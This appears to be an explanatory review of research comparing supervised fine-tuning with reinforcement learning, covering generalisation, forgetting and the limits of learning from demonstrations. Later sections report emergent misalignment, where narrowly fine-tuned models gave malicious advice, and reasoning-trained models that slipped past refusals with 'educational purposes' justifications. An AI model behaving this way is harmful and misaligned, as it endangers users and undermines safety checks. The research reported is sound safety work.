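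The researchers first reproduced the failure. Accuracy under new instructions typically rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, though Qwen2.5-7B kept some of its ability in the card game. They then gave the models prompts with the new instructions but marked the answers by the old ones. In Sokoban, and in the card game with Llama-3.1-8B, the models did nearly as well as on the original task. They could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the part of the prompt that had changed.

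Every training prompt contained the same rule, so reading it never helped the model predict the answer. A model that ignored the rule could reach the same SFT loss as one that followed it.

Lin and colleagues therefore varied the rule during training. In Sokoban, they replaced the names of the four moves with random words in every example and explained each word in the prompt. In the card game, they used several sets of values for the face cards, such as counting them all as 8, all as 9, or as 7, 8 and 9. Accuracy with unfamiliar instructions rose sharply. Scores collapsed on the test marked by the old rules, which confirmed that the models were now following the prompt. A penalty to keep the model close to its starting point also helped, but less.

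Varied prompts did not make the models good at harder puzzles with larger boards, more boxes or a fifth card. Training on chains of thought helped with those puzzles, and combining it with varied prompts matched or beat RL on these tasks.

This is strong evidence against blaming the loss alone, since the researchers changed only the data. But in training they varied the same part of the prompt that they planned to vary in the test, and a developer may not know which part of a user's request will be unfamiliar. The chains of thought also came from a model that had already learned each task through RL. The researchers sampled 16 answers per problem from this version of Qwen3-8B and kept the correct ones for SFT.

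*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images, also looks for the cause in the training data and proposes filtering that data to narrow the gap.

### Giving SFT as many answers as RL

Card games and box puzzles are much narrower than the tasks people want language models to do. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on 12 benchmarks from other fields, including science, planning and language understanding. RL raised the average maths score from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average on the other benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8.

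SFT on one correct answer per problem brought similar gains to RL in maths but smaller ones elsewhere. The researchers took answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and from a copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained with RL. Training on the RL-trained model's answers carried over better to other fields, perhaps because they were closer to how the model being fine-tuned already wrote. The best set took 70% of its answers from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B, but SFT on that set still produced a weaker model than RL did.

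Hou and colleagues then pointed out that the comparison was unequal, because RL had produced eight rollouts for each problem while SFT had received only one answer per problem. They changed the SFT data in steps, using records of the RL run to decide how many answers each problem should have.

| SFT data | Approximate size | Performance outside maths |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer to each problem | 15,000 | Clearly behind RL |
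| One correct answer to each problem that RL had solved | 10,000 | Better than with 15,000 |
| As many correct answers as RL had found | 39,000 | Slightly behind RL |
| As many answers as RL had produced, right or wrong | 138,000 | About level with RL |
| The same number, with 90% from the RL-trained copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B | 138,000 | Ahead of RL |

About 98,000 of the 138,000 answers had wrong final results, but the researchers suggest that they still contained useful steps. Yu and colleagues cite research that supports this idea, in which training on incorrect chains of thought improved performance on unfamiliar tasks. The larger sets also required more computation, but a separate experiment by Hou and colleagues supported their view that the data mattered, not just the longer training.

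#### Rare methods

The researchers think more answers help because they include more ways of solving problems. They had another model label the methods in each answer, which gave 138 methods, many of them rare. In larger datasets, more of the rare methods appeared at least 100 times. Models trained on the larger datasets used rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and solved more questions with them.

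The first part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A method that appears 20 times in a dataset will appear about 160 times in one eight times as large, even if the mix of methods stays the same, so more methods will pass the threshold of 100 in the larger dataset. The models' behaviour on MMLU-Pro is better evidence, although rare methods may have become more common simply because the models were reasoning better in general.

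Hou and colleagues also prove a version of their argument for a very small, simplified model. Each question has K correct methods, and the demonstrations use one of them often and the others rarely. RL rewards every correct method equally and gives each a probability of about 1/K, while SFT favours the common method. When new problems need a particular method, SFT handles them if at least 1/log K of the demonstrations use that method, but is right at most half the time if the share is 1/K or less.

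In the simplified model, RL starts with no preference among the methods, whereas a real model starts with strong preferences and can learn only from the methods it tries. RL may therefore spread probability much less evenly in practice.

#### Format and the debt to RL

Some of the measured gap probably comes from how models present their answers. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10%. The untrained model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and the model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem 1.1%. A score so far below chance suggests that the scoring program often could not find an answer to mark. On a planning benchmark, the model trained with SFT on the RL-trained copy's answers scored 58.0 and the RL model scored 50.1. An average over 12 such tests mixes differences in reasoning with differences in format.

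A developer cannot use the best recipe to avoid RL, because the best mixtures took 70% and 90% of their answers from a model that RL had already trained, and the number of answers per problem came from the same RL run. The experiment does show that SFT can pass on abilities that carry over to other fields when suitable answers are available.

### Poor solutions and weak models

Ren and colleagues also trained models on maths and tested them in other fields, but kept the training schedule fixed and compared four datasets. The first contained their long, checked chains of thought. The second contained only the short worked solutions that followed those chains. The third contained low-quality solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection. The fourth contained long chains of thought from Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. These are the results for Qwen3-14B.

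| Training data | Maths (MATH500) | Competition maths (AIME24) | Coding | Science | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Long chains of thought | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Short solutions only | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath | 74.8% | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown | 91.5% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

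Fine-tuning on the NuminaMath solutions lowered the model's coding score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Its maths scores fell too, so the model had not learned maths at the expense of coding; the solutions were poor training material for it. A researcher who had tried only this dataset might have wrongly concluded that SFT on maths harms everything else.

Countdown is very similar to the card game used by Chu and colleagues, yet training on it improved coding, science and maths. The main difference is that the card game demonstrations gave only the finished formula for each hand, while the Countdown demonstrations were long chains of thought that included trying a combination, checking the total and going back when it was wrong. These steps are useful in many other tasks. For Qwen3-14B, training on long chains of thought from Countdown gave better results on both maths tests, coding and science than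 training on short solutions to a wide range of maths problems.

Training also carried over from programming to maths. When Ren and colleagues replaced the maths examples with long chains of thought about programming, the AIME24 score reached 60.3%, not far below the 66.0% from training on maths.

#### Which models benefit

The same data helped some models much more than others.

| Base model | Coding, before and after | Science, before and after | Instruction following, before and after |
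|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 37.5%, 55.1% | 44.1%, 63.3% | 64.2%, 68.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.1%, 31.0% | 39.7%, 48.5% | 54.8%, 56.6% |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 17.6%, 26.0% | 20.9%, 41.4% | 51.1%, 46.9% |

Model size alone does not explain the pattern, because InternLM2.5-20B is the largest of the three but had the lowest scores before training. Ren and colleagues also tested models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. They report that weaker models gained little or got worse, sometimes even in maths, and tended to write very long answers. Those models seem to have copied the length of the demonstrations without learning when to check a step or try a different approach.

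The experiments compare SFT with the base model, so they show that SFT can carry over to new fields, but not that it does so as well as RL. The fields were absent from the fine-tuning data but not from the model's earlier training, so the long chains of reasoning may have taught the model to use habits it already had.

The length of the demonstrations may also explain why studies disagree about when performance on other tasks rises and falls. Ren and colleagues found that it dipped and then recovered, while Yu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it rose and then fell. Yu and colleagues suggest that the tasks may account for the difference. The card game and Sokoban experiments fit this explanation. They used short answers and a fixed rule, and accuracy under new instructions rose briefly and then collapsed.

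### Looking inside the models

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, defend the original claim by examining what SFT and RL change inside a model. They trained two Qwen base models on maths, using the same dataset for SFT and RL, and tested them on maths and on five sets of general questions.

| Model | MATH500: base, SFT, RL | Average of five general tests: base, SFT, RL |
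|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.0, 68.4, 77.0 | 38.0, 32.6, 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0, 69.2, 71.4 | 53.7, 40.8, 55.6 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between RL and SFT outside maths comes mostly from SFT lowering scores, since RL raised them by only about two points on average. Much of SFT's loss comes from one test, CommonsenseQA, where the score fell from 77.6 to 30.1. Without that test, SFT's average loss is 4.2 points instead of 12.9. The results are therefore at least as much about models losing old abilities as about new ones carrying over to other tasks.

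The researchers compared the models internally using a sparse crosscoder. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. The crosscoder learns to rebuild these lists for several models from one shared set of features, with only a few active at a time. If a feature contributes heavily to rebuilding the SFT model's numbers but hardly at all to the base model's, SFT probably introduced it.

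The base model and the trained models shared most features. SFT quickly added many specialised features, which then changed little. RL made smaller changes that continued throughout training and left more of the base model's features intact.

Shi and colleagues then looked for the features behind RL's success on new tasks. They collected questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, then selected the features that were more active in the RL model on these questions in every task they examined. Switching these features off in the RL model substantially lowered its performance. Amplifying them in the base model improved its performance, even on tasks that the researchers had not used to find the features.

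These interventions are good evidence that the features help the RL model answer unfamiliar questions, but weaker evidence about SFT in general. The researchers chose the features from RL's successes and did not run the same search on an SFT model that had transferred well. The two methods also trained on different answers, even though they shared a dataset, because RL generates many new answers to each question. SFT on the 138,000 answers used by Hou and colleagues, or on long chains of thought, might produce different features.

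### What survives of the claim

The original experiments accurately describe one kind of training, in which every demonstration has the same instructions and only a bare answer. A model trained this way can learn to ignore the instructions, and Lin and colleagues reproduced that failure before they fixed it. The broader claim that SFT inherently memorises does not hold, because changing the data while keeping the same loss produced models that followed new rules, improved in new fields and, in some experiments, did better than RL.

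RL still has a practical advantage because it produces the kind of data SFT seems to need. It generates many answers to each problem, in the model's own style and at a level the model can manage. The SFT models that matched or beat RL here learned largely from answers by RL-trained models. None of these experiments shows that demonstrations written by labellers carry over to new tasks as well as RL does, and collecting eight or more human answers to every prompt would be expensive.

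Most of the evidence also comes from tasks whose answers a program can check. Lin and colleagues say their conclusions may not extend to open-ended or creative writing, and RL based on human preferences may carry over differently from RL based on correct answers.

A developer who relies on SFT can still make the failure seen in the card game less likely by varying anything in the prompt that users might change, such as tool names, units or the required format. The developer can also keep some kinds of variation out of training and use them as a test. If the model does badly on that test, marking its answers by the old instructions will show whether it ignored the new ones or cannot do the task. Reading some of the failures will also reveal any correct answers that the marking program did not recognise.

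## Checking what the model has lost or changed elsewhere

Fine-tuning can make a model fail at tasks it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It can also change the model's behaviour in situations unrelated to the training data, for example by making it more willing to help with a crime. To detect either problem, a developer has to compare the model with the version from before fine-tuning, since that version may have had the same failings. Developers often start with a model that already follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, so fine-tuning can damage more than it could in a base model.

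### A before-and-after check

The developer gives both versions of the model the same tests, with the same prompts and sampling settings. The tests should cover old skills, refusals of harmful requests and behaviour in ordinary conversation, because one can get worse while the others do not.

An average score can hide serious damage. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions. The model's chemistry score rose from 32.1% to 66.2%, but most of its older skills got worse.

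| Old skill | Before | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 74.3 | 35.3 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 47.9 | 36.8 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 65.8 | 54.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.7 | 64.6 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 62.0 | 55.0 |
| Resolving pronouns (Winogrande) | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| Average | 65.5 | 53.4 |

The average fell by 12 points, while instruction following fell by 39 and one score rose.

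Rare bad behaviour takes many samples to find. If a model gives a malicious answer to a question 1% of the time, the chance that 50 sampled answers include no malicious ones is 0.99^50, or about 61%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 or 100 answers to each question.

### Why other authors' answers move a model further

Suppose a model solves a maths problem with algebra 40% of the time and with a diagram 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other half of the time. One copy trains on its own correct answers, which makes it use both methods more often, in the same ratio as before. Another trains on demonstrations by someone who always draws a diagram. After training, both copies are right 95% of the time.

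| Answer | Before | Trained on its own correct answers | Trained on the other author's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, right | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Diagram, right | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The distance from the original model is the KL divergence:

KL = Σ p_before × log(p_before / p_after)

The distance from the original model is 0.83 for the copy trained on its own answers and 1.76 for the second copy, which lost a working method as well as its mistakes. The first copy keeps the original's ratio of four algebra answers to each diagram, so no other distribution that is right 95% of the time is closer to the original.

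In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed that this distance determines how much a model forgets. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry or the use of software tools, some with SFT and some with RL, and tested them on the six old skills in the table above. They left out the usual RL penalty for moving away from the starting model. RL improved the new skill with almost no loss of old ones, while SFT reached similar scores only by losing old skills. In maths, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop in old skills.

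To look for the cause, the researchers ran a much smaller experiment. They trained a simple network to recognise clothes and handwritten digits, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the network could be correct in many ways. The researchers measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes and looked for what predicted this forgetting. KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in the network's weights accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

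In the small experiment, the researchers could also calculate which set of correct labels was closest to the network's existing behaviour. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL, which is strong evidence that, at least in the small network, the choice of target answers mattered more than the training method. In the chemistry experiment, RL without any penalty for wrong answers preserved old skills as well as ordinary RL did, which suggests that the advantage came from training on the model's own answers.

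Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger shift on the new task damages old skills. One possible cause is the interference Kaplan and colleagues found between similar facts.

### How fresh the model's own answers must be

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and RL on Llama and Qwen models that already followed instructions. The SFT data were correct answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table shows, in percentage points, the gain on the training task and the average loss on other tasks, including maths and two safety tests. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

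| Model and training task | SFT: gain, loss | RL: gain, loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 25.2, 27.8 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic game | 25.5, 36.4 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction following | 24.2, 5.6 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4, 14.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic game | 10.4, 29.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

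The Llama model also got worse at ordinary conversation after SFT on the arithmetic game. An automatic judge preferred the model's replies to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time before training, 0% after SFT and 42.0% after RL.

Two smaller models still forgot a great deal after SFT on their own correct answers, which the researchers had collected once, before training. They forgot less than after SFT on the larger model's answers in three of six cases, and more in the other three. A fixed set of answers stops being on-policy as soon as the model starts to change, and repeated training on it still favours particular wordings. When the researchers instead collected new answers at the start of each epoch, Qwen models matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting.

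Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. When they trained a small Qwen model on general knowledge, training on its own answers produced a smaller divergence than training on the larger model's answers (3.0 against 9.2), but its scores on other tasks fell slightly more (14.0 points against 11.9). They estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so some of the scatter may be noise.

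Later results are mixed on whether models that move further from their starting point forget more. *GFT* (2026) found that SFT moved a small maths model furthest and made it forget most. But in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the RL model kept more of its old skill than the SFT model despite a larger KL divergence from its starting point. A developer can compute this divergence during training without any old data, so it is a useful warning sign, but it cannot replace tests of the old skills.

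Forgetting may also depend on how well the demonstrations match the model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Google's Gemma-3-12B than in Qwen3-14B, and attributes the difference to the closer match between the two Qwen models. However, Gemma had already been tuned to follow instructions and Qwen3-14B had not, so Gemma had more to lose. In the table above, the Llama model forgot more than Qwen on every task, even though another Llama model had written the answers.

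### Letting the model write its own version

RL needs a way to score answers, and many developers have only demonstrations. They can use self-distillation, as Zhu and colleagues did. In this method, a copy of the model that is given the demonstration acts as teacher to a copy that is not, called the student. Shenfeld and colleagues had the student write the training answers and compared the method with ordinary SFT on three tasks.

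| New task | New-task score: before, SFT, self-distillation | Old-skill average: before, SFT, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1, 66.2, 70.2 | 65.5, 53.4, 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9, 63.2, 70.6 | 65.5, 56.0, 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1, 35.5, 40.2 | 65.5, 60.2, 65.4 |

Self-distillation also preserved a model's tendency to reason at length. The medical demonstrations contained no chains of thought, and SFT on them shortened the answers of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300 and lowered its medical accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With self-distillation, the answers stayed long and accuracy rose to 43.7%.

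Self-distillation taught the model facts about disasters that happened after its original training. The model then answered 89% of direct questions correctly, compared with 80% after SFT, and 98% of indirect ones, compared with 80%. This appears to conflict with the earlier finding that on-policy distillation teaches skills but not facts. The direction of the KL divergence may explain the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results by weighting tokens by the teacher's probabilities, so a name the student would almost never write could still have a large effect.

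Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It did worse than SFT on a model with 3 billion parameters, which was too weak to learn much from a demonstration in its prompt. It also did not work well for turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length. The trained models sometimes learned phrases such as "Based on the text...", although their prompts included no such text.

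A related method replaces the demonstration in the teacher's prompt with feedback on the student's attempts. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model this way on coding problems and reported a better balance between learning and forgetting than with RL. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on four tasks in a row: maths, science, tool use and coding. The self-distilled model learned maths faster than the one trained with RL, reaching 56.4% against 44.7%, but had dropped to 34.4% by the end of the sequence, close to the 32.7% it started from. Its tool-use score fell from 48.9% to 9.9%. Another version, whose teacher changed more quickly, fell to nearly zero. The model trained with RL finished above its starting level in every area.

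Wang and colleagues conclude that on-policy data alone does not prevent forgetting. Self-distillation corrects every token, so it also reinforces the teacher's errors and mannerisms throughout. Wang's team tested a sequence of tasks, which is harder than a single new task, although the version of self-distillation that learns from demonstrations also kept its skills through a sequence of three.

### Reasoning improves and refusals weaken

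According to Zhang and colleagues, Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on benign answers made a model somewhat less safe, though harmful data did more damage.

Ren and colleagues found a similar side effect in their experiments on maths. They gave three base models harmful requests before and after training and counted how often an automatic judge gave the answer the worst possible score. SFT on long chains of thought substantially raised this rate in all three models. Training on the same problems and final solutions without the chains raised it much less, so the written reasoning caused most of the increase.

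The base models often gave a short refusal. After training on chains of thought, a model would begin with warnings, then write a justification such as "for educational purposes", then give the harmful details with caveats. Such justifications appeared in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training without chains of thought and 67.3% after training with them. A program detected these patterns, and it may exaggerate the difference because longer responses give it more text to search. But across checkpoints of the models trained on chains of thought, the share of such responses rose and fell almost exactly with the rate of harmful answers.

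Ren and colleagues suggest that the models learned to keep looking for ways past obstacles, including refusals. If so, the persistence that improved coding and science also weakened safety, and a developer cannot assume that a model stays as safe when its reasoning improves.

### When the training spreads too far

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a more extreme side effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

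Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 unrelated prompts. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on wrong answers produced such behaviour in every field, and subtly wrong answers produced slightly more of it than obviously wrong ones. Models trained on the correct answers, or on secure code, did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on a narrow subject was not enough to cause it.

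The rate of misaligned answers depends on the data and the model. In OpenAI's experiments, fine-tuning on insecure code had a weaker effect than fine-tuning on bad advice. OpenAI's paper also cites work by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time.

Testing only whether a model refuses harmful requests could miss misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an affected model can still refuse a direct request for harm while giving malicious answers to open-ended questions.

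#### Why it spreads

One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, and that training on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones. The OpenAI researchers looked for internal features that became more active after fine-tuning, much as Shi and colleagues did for RL. The most influential feature usually responded to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers.

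Zhang and colleagues also consider the possibility that the model forgets its safety training and partly returns to its earlier behaviour. On two of their three question sets, most fine-tuned models tended to do worst where the pre-trained model had also done badly, but the correlation was modest, at about 0.3. Forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI found the same effect in a version of GPT-4o without safety training.

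In emergent misalignment, the model learns something much broader than the examples require. This is almost the opposite of the failure in the card game, where the model kept using its old rule after the prompt had changed it. Both can happen because the SFT loss measures only how well the model predicts the example answers, and the model can predict them well after learning any one of several lessons. For example, "write insecure code" and "be malicious" both fit a set of insecure programs. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that the broad lesson is easier for a model to learn than the narrow one. They tried various learning-rate schedules and found none that let the model fit the bad examples equally well with much less harm elsewhere.

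SFT therefore has weaknesses other than memorisation, and a method that makes a model generalise more widely may also spread the model's faults. OpenAI produced the same effect with RL by rewarding bad advice. Developers can also use this broad generalisation to teach a model values deliberately.

### Remedies and their costs

Mixing old examples into the training data helps preserve old behaviour, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows why in a simple mathematical model with one old behaviour and one new one. The SFT loss is lowest when the model produces the two behaviours in the same proportions as the training data, so training on new examples alone drives the old behaviour to zero, while including 20% old examples keeps it at 20%. With a real model, the prompt often indicates which behaviour is wanted, so the proportions need not match so exactly.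 The developer needs suitable old data, which the makers of the model may not have released. If a fifth of the examples are old, covering the same number of new ones requires training on about 25% more examples in total.

A developer without the old training data can still restore some of the skills a model lost during SFT. The fine-tuned model answers general prompts, and the developer trains it towards the original model's probabilities. In the chemistry experiment, this raised the average score on old skills from 53.4 to 60.2 and barely changed the score on the new task, but it added another stage of training.

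Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but kept the model from reaching the same score on the new task, even with more epochs. LoRA also limits how far the weights move (*Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, 2026), but it does not prevent emergent misalignment, which Turner and colleagues produced with the smallest possible LoRA adapter. A penalty for diverging from the base model also slows some of the learning the developer wants.

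The form of on-policy rewriting that takes the least compute has the model rewrite the demonstrations once, before training. *iSDFT* (2026) traces it to work by Yang and colleagues in 2024. Collecting new answers from the model each epoch protects old skills better, but it requires repeated generation and a way to discard wrong answers. Self-distillation doesn't need to filter out wrong answers, but it can turn a ten-hour SFT run into one of about 40 hours.

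None of these methods makes bad demonstrations safe, so the data still needs checking. In OpenAI's experiments, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. The feature linked to malicious characters became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, a level at which behavioural tests detected nothing.

Repairing a model can take surprisingly little data. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers from the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, but the model still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. A developer who repairs a model this way needs to test for the original fault as well as the behaviour that spread from it.

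## Why copying answers does not teach which answer is better

Suppose ten labellers answer the same prompt, a question about whether it is safe to take two medicines together. Six write acceptable answers, three write excellent ones and one writes a misleading one. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the six acceptable answers as one answer and the three excellent ones as another. If a model gives the acceptable, excellent and misleading answers probabilities of a, b and c, its average loss on the ten demonstrations is:

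loss = −(0.6 log a + 0.3 log b + 0.1 log c)

The loss is lowest when a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, the same shares as in the data. A model that fits these demonstrations perfectly therefore misleads one user in ten. The table compares it with two models that most people would rather use.

| Model | Acceptable | Excellent | Misleading | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the labellers' shares | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 |
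| Rarely misleads | 66% | 33% | 1% | 1.04 |
| Nearly always excellent | 1% | 98% | 1% | 3.23 |

Both of the better models have a higher loss. All ten labellers might agree on which answer is best and which is worst, but the loss depends only on how many of them wrote each answer. Hiring a hundred more labellers with the same habits would only make the model's estimate of how often labellers write each answer more precise.

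A developer can change the shares when the model generates answers. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, giving 78% acceptable, 20% excellent and 2% misleading answers. Always choosing the most likely answer gives an acceptable one every time. Both settings favour the most common kind of answer, so they reduce the share of excellent answers as well as misleading ones.

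Selecting the demonstrations works better. If somebody picks the three excellent answers and the developer trains on those alone, the same loss leads to an excellent answer every time. SFT can therefore pass on a preference if somebody has already compared the answers. This is part of what the careful filtering for LIMA and Llama 2 achieved. But selecting only the excellent answers discards seven of the ten the developer paid for, and the model learns nothing about what was wrong with them.

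Real datasets usually have one answer per prompt, so good and bad answers are spread across many similar prompts. The model still learns from all of them, and nothing in the data marks which labellers were careless.

### What a demonstration leaves out

#### Bad answers

The SFT loss includes only the tokens of the demonstration. Raising the probability of one token lowers the probabilities of the other tokens at that position, but a bad answer often shares most of its wording and style with a good one. Training on the good answer can therefore make the bad one more likely too.

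In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues in which people had chosen between two answers. They trained the model only on the chosen answers but also tracked the probability of the rejected ones. Both probabilities rose together, and some rejected answers ended up more likely than the chosen ones.

A rise in both probabilities is not harmful in itself. OPT-350M had to learn to write dialogue, and the rejected answers were also dialogue, so they became more likely too. The answers users see depend on the relative probabilities of good and bad ones. If training raises a good answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.010 and a bad one's from 0.001 to 0.008, the good answer becomes more likely than the bad one, but only by five to four. The experiment used one very small model, and the balance may be better in larger ones.

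The researchers' remedy adds a penalty to the SFT loss:

penalty = log(1 + odds of the rejected answer / odds of the chosen answer)

The odds are P/(1 − P), where P is the model's typical probability for a token of that answer. When the two answers have equal odds, the penalty is 0.69. When the chosen answer's odds are ten times as high, the penalty falls to 0.10. GPT-4 compared answers from Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, with answers from DaVinci003. It preferred Phi-2's answers 48.4% of the time after SFT, 50.6% after SFT followed by DPO, and 71.8% after training with the penalty. Since DPO also uses rejected answers, access to bad examples does not explain the whole gain, some of which may come from differences in training settings.

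Bad examples help only if they are worse than the good ones. The SPIN method pairs each demonstration with one of the model's own answers, which it treats as inferior. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified version of SPIN makes the same updates as SFT on average. The model produces each answer in proportion to the probability it already has, so the updates that make its own answers less likely cancel out on average. In the ten-labeller example, once the model had learned to produce answers in the same proportions as the labellers, 30% of the answers treated as inferior would be excellent.

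#### Words that matter more than others

The supervised fine-tuning loss gives every token of an answer the same weight, whatever the consequences of getting it wrong. Suppose a correct answer about medicines includes "do not take these together" and elsewhere begins a sentence with "However" where "But" would do just as well. One model gives "not" a probability of 0.9 and "However" a probability of 0.1. A second model reverses these two probabilities and matches the first on every other token. Both models have the same loss on this answer, but the second is more likely to leave "not" out of the warning.

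| Model | Probability of "not" | Probability of "However" | Loss on the two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Suppose two models have the same loss. Model A may give dangerous advice up to 30% of the time, while model B sometimes writes "But" where the example answer uses another word. Further training would correct both models' word choices equally strongly, although only model A's needs correcting.

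A person comparing two complete answers would immediately reject the one missing the word "not". But that verdict applies to the whole answer and does not identify the missing word as the reason. A model may need many such verdicts to learn what good answers have in common, whereas a demonstration provides a target for every token.

#### Readers who want different things

Some prompts have no single best answer. A nurse may want exact doses and the reason for the risk, while a worried parent may want a plain yes or no. If half the demonstrations suit each reader and the prompt does not show who is asking, a model trained on them will give half its users the wrong kind of answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a book on deep learning theory, contrasts SFT, which treats one chosen answer as the target, with comparisons, which only require one answer to be better than another.

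But comparisons do not settle disagreements between people. Suppose readers fall into three equal groups with the following preferences among a short, a detailed and a cautious answer.

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Detailed | Cautious |
| 2 | Detailed | Cautious | Short |
| 3 | Cautious | Short | Detailed |

Two-thirds of readers might prefer short answers to detailed ones, while two-thirds prefer detailed answers to cautious ones and two-thirds prefer cautious answers to short ones. These preferences form a cycle, so a reward model that gives each answer a single score must get at least one of them wrong. Swamy and colleagues point out that such cycles can arise whenever developers pool the judgements of people with different views.

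Adding information about the reader to the prompt deals with this problem more directly. SFT can teach the model to give the detailed answer when the prompt identifies the reader as a nurse, as long as the demonstrations include different kinds of reader.

#### Preferences that people cannot put into words

A labeller may notice that an explanation sounds condescending but be unable to write a warmer one or say which phrase is at fault. The labeller's own demonstrations will then lack warmth, and written guidelines cannot describe it precisely enough for anyone else to write warmer answers. The same labeller can still choose the warmer of two answers.

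A single choice between two answers conveys very little about a rater's preferences. In Zhao's example, a rater comparing two answers to a medical question prefers a cautious one that admits uncertainty to a shorter one that leaves out an important warning. This choice does not show how much the rater valued caution, how much they minded the extra length, or which of two longer answers they would prefer. A model can learn such trade-offs only from many choices between varied pairs.

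### The limit set by the authors

If people can recognise better answers than they can write, a model that copies their writing will fall short of what they want. Meta ran into this limit with Llama 2, when the check of 180 examples led its team to move effort from writing answers to comparing them. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that many of the team had at first preferred demonstrations, which carry more information per example, and had regarded reinforcement learning as unstable. They changed their minds because reinforcement learning proved highly effective for the time and money it took.

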